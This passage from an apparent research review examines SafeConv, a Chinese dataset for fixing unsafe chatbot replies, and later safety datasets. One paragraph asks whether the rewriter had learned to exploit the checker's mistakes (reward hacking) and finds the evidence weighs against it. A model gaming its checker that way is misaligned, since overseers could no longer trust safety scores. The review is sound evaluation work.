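| Coherence | 2.27 | 2.29 | 2.39 |
| Informativeness | 2.85 | 2.75 | 2.79 |

Zhang and colleagues say that the human ratings show relative reductions of 56.1% and 82.9%, similar to the checker's, and conclude that the checker is trustworthy. But these figures are differences in percentage points (92.6 − 36.5 and 92.6 − 9.7). The relative reductions are 60.6% and 89.5%, so the rewriter performed better than the paper reports.

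A bigger problem is that it's unclear which replies people rated. The paper describes the sample as 100 randomly chosen cases that the rewriter had successfully converted from unsafe to safe, which means the checker had passed all of them after rewriting. If the safety ratings are for those cases, people found 36.5% of the replies unsafe even though the checker had passed them. Only about 41 of every 100 flagged replies would then have become safe, instead of the 64 that the checker counted.

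The safety ratings may instead come from a new sample of flagged replies, chosen regardless of whether the rewriting had succeeded. The paper doesn't mention such a sample, but this reading seems more likely than the first.

The human figure of 36.5% nearly matches the checker's 35.7% for all flagged replies, whereas the checker's figure would have been zero on a sample of successes. The percentages also don't fit the sample the paper describes. Five ratings for each of 100 replies make 500 ratings, so every percentage should be a multiple of 0.2, but 36.5 and 9.7 are not. Some ratings may be missing, or the sample may have been a different size.

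If the sample was fresh, the ratings suggest that the rewriter hadn't simply learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. If it had, people would have objected to replies that the checker passed. After the further training, people objected to fewer replies than the checker flagged. Welbl and colleagues saw a similar pattern. After they strongly detoxified their model, human raters considered most of the texts with high toxicity scores harmless. The evidence is still thin, since Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the five raters agreed or whether the raters knew which replies were rewritten.

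### Quality, copying and half-finished corrections

The quality ratings were meant to show whether the rewriter takes a shortcut, such as answering "I don't know" to everything. It apparently doesn't, because informativeness fell by only 0.1 after rewriting. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to cases where the rewriter deletes unsafe content without replacing it. They also suggest that the further training made replies more fluent and coherent, but these gains could easily be chance. They are about 0.1 on a five-point scale, the sample was small, no margin of error is given, and the reward covered only safety.

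Coherence was poor throughout, at 2.3 to 2.4 out of 5. The chatbots' original replies often didn't make sense, and the rewriter didn't fix that. This matters because canned responses would almost always be safe, so the rewriter's advantage over them has to come from fitting the conversation better. Zhang and colleagues didn't collect ratings of canned responses to the same prompts, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

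Zhang and colleagues describe two main ways the rewriter fails, but don't say how common each is. In the first, it copies the unsafe response unchanged. They attribute this to training pairs in which the unsafe response and the safe alternative are nearly identical, from which the model learns that repeating the input is usually right.

The rewriter sometimes corrects only part of the problem. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt is "That idiot lost his wallet again" and the response calls the man "such a stupid person". The rewriter removes "stupid" and leaves "He is such a person", which is still an insult. They attribute this to annotation errors. Another possible cause is that removing one word is often enough in the training data, so the rewriter does the same when the whole sentence needs to change.

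## Use of the dataset since publication, 2023 to 2026

Researchers seem to have made little use of SafeConv. A brief search of research papers and the web found two papers that cite it, but none that reports training or testing a model on it. Such papers may still exist, and a company could have used the files without publishing anything.

### Cited but not used

In *Using Information Retrieval Techniques to Automatically Repurpose Existing Dialogue Datasets*, Ajayi, Negi and colleagues (2024) wanted to obtain safe replies to unsafe messages without paying people to write them. They describe SafeConv in one sentence and run their experiments on DiaSafety. They trained a classifier on 2,000 DiaSafety examples and used it to label the rest. They counted an exchange as safe only if the classifier labelled the reply safe both on its own and together with the message it answered. They then replaced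 the reply in each unsafe exchange with the safe DiaSafety reply that best matched the user's message.

A borrowed reply is free, but it was written to answer someone else, so it falls between a canned response and SafeConv's safe alternatives. Some of the borrowed replies were probably also unsafe, because the classifier got only 75% of test cases right. Cost is a weak objection to SafeConv, since 57,600 RMB for 26,847 unsafe responses is about 2 RMB each. Ajayi and colleagues were training an English chatbot, so language is a simpler explanation for their choice of DiaSafety.

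Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues also seem to have overlooked SafeConv in *SafetyPrompts*, their review of 144 open datasets on language model safety published between June 2018 and December 2024. SafeConv appears to meet their criteria, since it is public, concerns safety and consists of text in a chat format. But it is missing from the references of both the review and its longer 2024 preprint, whose appendix lists all 144 datasets. They started with datasets they knew, asked other researchers for suggestions, and then followed the references in each dataset's paper. This method can easily miss a dataset that hardly anyone cites, and they say they probably missed some. SafeConv would have been a useful addition, because only 10 of the 144 datasets are solely in Chinese and only 6 consist of good replies for training a model.

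Few safety datasets become standard. Röttger and colleagues checked the release documents of 29 leading language models and found results on at least one open safety dataset for 13 of them. The developers had used only 14 such datasets in total.

SafeConv covers only one language, which also limits its use. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 papers and say they left out those about only one language, so they had no reason to include SafeConv. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* describes a contest whose organisers translated existing datasets into seven languages, which gave entrants the same conversations in each.

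### The same plan for contradictions

Five of SafeConv's six authors later applied the same approach to chatbots that contradict themselves. *Inconsistent dialogue responses and how to recover from them* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents CIDER, a dataset of 27,180 Chinese dialogues. About two-thirds come from the LCCC corpus, and the rest from an existing set of written conversations about the news.

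For each dialogue, an annotator wrote a new message that contradicted something the same speaker had said. The annotator then explained the contradiction and wrote a question the other speaker could ask to clear it up. In one example, a speaker says they went to the supermarket yesterday, then says they have been at home for the past four days. The other speaker asks which is true. The researchers checked 10% of the finished dialogues, compared with 1% for SafeConv.

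CIDER also tests its checker on other groups' data. The checker, another small RoBERTa model, predicts whether the latest message in a conversation contradicts what came before. Its F1 was 90.5 on CIDER's own test dialogues but only 23.0 on CDConv, a collection of conversations between people and a bot.

One likely reason is that annotators wrote all of CIDER's contradictory messages, while the consistent ones came from the original conversations. The checker could do well by recognising the annotators' style. In a second version of the task, the checker compared two messages at a time, and annotators had written one message in every pair, whether the pair was contradictory or not. Without that shortcut, the checker caught 69% of CIDER's contradictions instead of 92%.

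The SafeConv checker can't use the same shortcut, because the dataset's safe and unsafe responses both come from Weibo users. But the results show that a score on a dataset's own test set can greatly overstate performance on other data, and nobody seems to have tested the SafeConv checker outside its own dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also tested large language models of the time, such as ChatGPT, on CIDER. These models resolved contradictions better than a BART model trained on the dataset, but were poor at detecting them. SafeConv's rewriter is also a BART model, so by 2024 a general language model might have rewritten unsafe replies better, while a specially trained checker was probably still useful.

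### Keeping the speaker's anger

The dataset most like SafeConv is ToxiRewriteCN, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025 and used to compare 17 language models. It contains 1,556 toxic Chinese texts, each with its toxic words marked and a non-toxic rewrite. SafeConv has the same two kinds of annotation for its unsafe responses, on a much larger scale, but the paper does not cite it. Wang and colleagues say theirs is the first Chinese dataset whose rewrites deliberately preserve the writer's emotional tone. That may well be true, since SafeConv's annotators had a different goal.

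Wang and colleagues want to help platforms handle users' messages. In their example, a customer complains about a slow delivery in insulting words. A filter would block the message, and an overly polite rewrite would make the complaint sound like a suggestion, so customer service would misunderstand it. A good rewrite removes the insult but keeps the anger. SafeConv's rewrites replace the words of a chatbot, which has no complaint to convey, so the new reply can be quite different from the old one. Replacing "stupid" with "careless" would suit both datasets. But the reply that recommends cockroaches has no toxic words to soften, so its rewrite has to recommend something else.

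ToxiRewriteCN also covers milder language than SafeConv. Wang and colleagues excluded hate speech and personal attacks, which they consider unsuitable for rewriting, whereas insults to the user are a main category in SafeConv. Qwen-Max, a large Chinese language model, drafted rewrites for 5,132 texts. Annotators discarded 2,856 of these texts as too toxic and 709 as not toxic. They accepted 482 of the remaining drafts unchanged, less than a third, and corrected the other 1,085. A final check removed 11 more texts.

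The table shows results for 6 of the 17 models, as percentages of their rewrites. One classifier judged whether each rewrite was toxic. Another sorted the rewrites into those that were still toxic, those that kept the tone without the toxicity, and those that were too polite.

| Model | No marked words left | Judged non-toxic | Tone kept | Too polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.2 | 88.2 | 67.2 | 14.6 |
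| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 80.9 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 93.2 | 72.9 | 56.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.2 | 68.4 | 48.6 | 11.2 |

GPT-4o's rewrites counted as non-toxic more often than any other model's. Removing the marked words was often not enough to make a text non-toxic. At least 17% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rewrites contained none of the marked words but still counted as toxic. The SafeConv rewriter failed in a similar way with "He is such a person".

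The classifiers aren't fully reliable, though. The first labelled 12% of GPT-4o's rewrites toxic, and the second 18%. Wang and colleagues also trained the first partly on ToxiRewriteCN and the second entirely on it, so both were later used to score texts they had been trained on.

GPT-4o had more trouble with dialogues than with single sentences. Its rewrites passed as non-toxic 97% of the time for ordinary single sentences, 80% for single-turn dialogues and under 56% for multi-turn dialogues. The last figure rests on about 34 dialogues, of which at most 19 passed, so the true rate could be from about 40% to 70%. Even 70% would be a clear drop. The drop matters for SafeConv's task because a chatbot's unsafe reply often comes several turns into a conversation.

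By contrast, GPT-4o's BLEU score rose from 41 on single sentences to 85 on single-turn dialogues. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra context makes the rewrites more fluent, but the score may have risen because most of a dialogue needs no change and can be copied.

In a separate test, people preferred a rewrite that kept the speaker's tone to a more polite one in 79 of 100 comparisons. But Wang and colleagues had asked which version better preserved the user's intent while removing the toxicity, and that wording favours keeping the tone. The result therefore doesn't show that people want a chatbot's corrected replies to stay angry.

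Human rewrites may still be worth training on. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on 1,000 of their examples, together with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The classifier then classified 84% of the model's rewrites as non-toxic, up from 73%. SafeConv has about 27 times as many unsafe responses with human rewrites, so training on it might also improve a current small model, although its annotators worked quickly. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

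Similar work continues in other languages. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes an entry in a contest to rewrite toxic sentences in 15 languages while keeping their meaning. The paper warns that users may see excessive rewriting as censorship.

A search found no 2026 results on rewriting toxic Chinese text. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes rewriting toxic text in datasets while keeping its meaning. A model trained on data cleaned this way would have less toxic language to imitate, whereas SafeConv's rewriter only corrects replies after a chatbot has produced them.

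### Longer answers and more dangerous requests

SafeConv came out eight months after ChatGPT, when the chatbots it was designed for were already becoming outdated. Its responses are short remarks by Weibo users. Current chatbots write much longer answers, and users ask them for advice and instructions. An answer that explains how to make a poison can be polite throughout, and the Weibo chat used to train a checker probably contains few such answers, if any.

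SparkShieldLab's *C-SafeQA*, a Chinese dataset from 2026, covers this newer kind of danger. It contains 37,660 answers from four language models. One of them, Qwen3.5, has 397 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the largest chatbot in the SafeConv experiments. The developers started with 269 risks, in areas such as illegal activity, self-harm and privacy. For each risk, they wrote two prompts, a direct request for harmful content and an indirect attempt to draw it out. They then altered the prompts in 21 ways, for example by translating them.

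The labels depend only on the answer, so a refusal can count as safe no matter how harmful the prompt is. Answers that can't be judged conclusively are labelled "disputed", a label SafeConv doesn't have.

C-SafeQA doesn't replace SafeConv, however. Every prompt is an attempt to obtain harmful content, so researchers can't use the dataset to test whether a chatbot would insult someone who has lost a wallet. It also doesn't label unsafe spans or provide safe alternatives. Users need approval to download it and may not use it commercially.

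Other new Chinese data is for filters that check what users ask. *CHILLGuard* (2026) presents 405,007 training samples, drawn from Weibo, X and Quora posts and from real prompts to AI systems. It criticises existing Chinese safety datasets for having too little harmful text originally written in Chinese, broad categories, and few veiled or culturally specific cases. SafeConv is less open to the criticisms about original Chinese text and veiled or culturally specific cases, because its dialogues all come from Weibo and include veiled insults. However, its released files have no categories, so the criticism about broad categories applies fully.

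Researchers are also still trying to locate what makes a conversation unsafe. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) looks for the turns that make a long conversation unsafe, instead of the words in a single reply. It compares its results with random choices, which SafeConv's test of the tagger did not do. It also measures how often deleting up to 15% of the user's words changes the verdict from unsafe to safe. The limit prevents a method from succeeding by removing everything.
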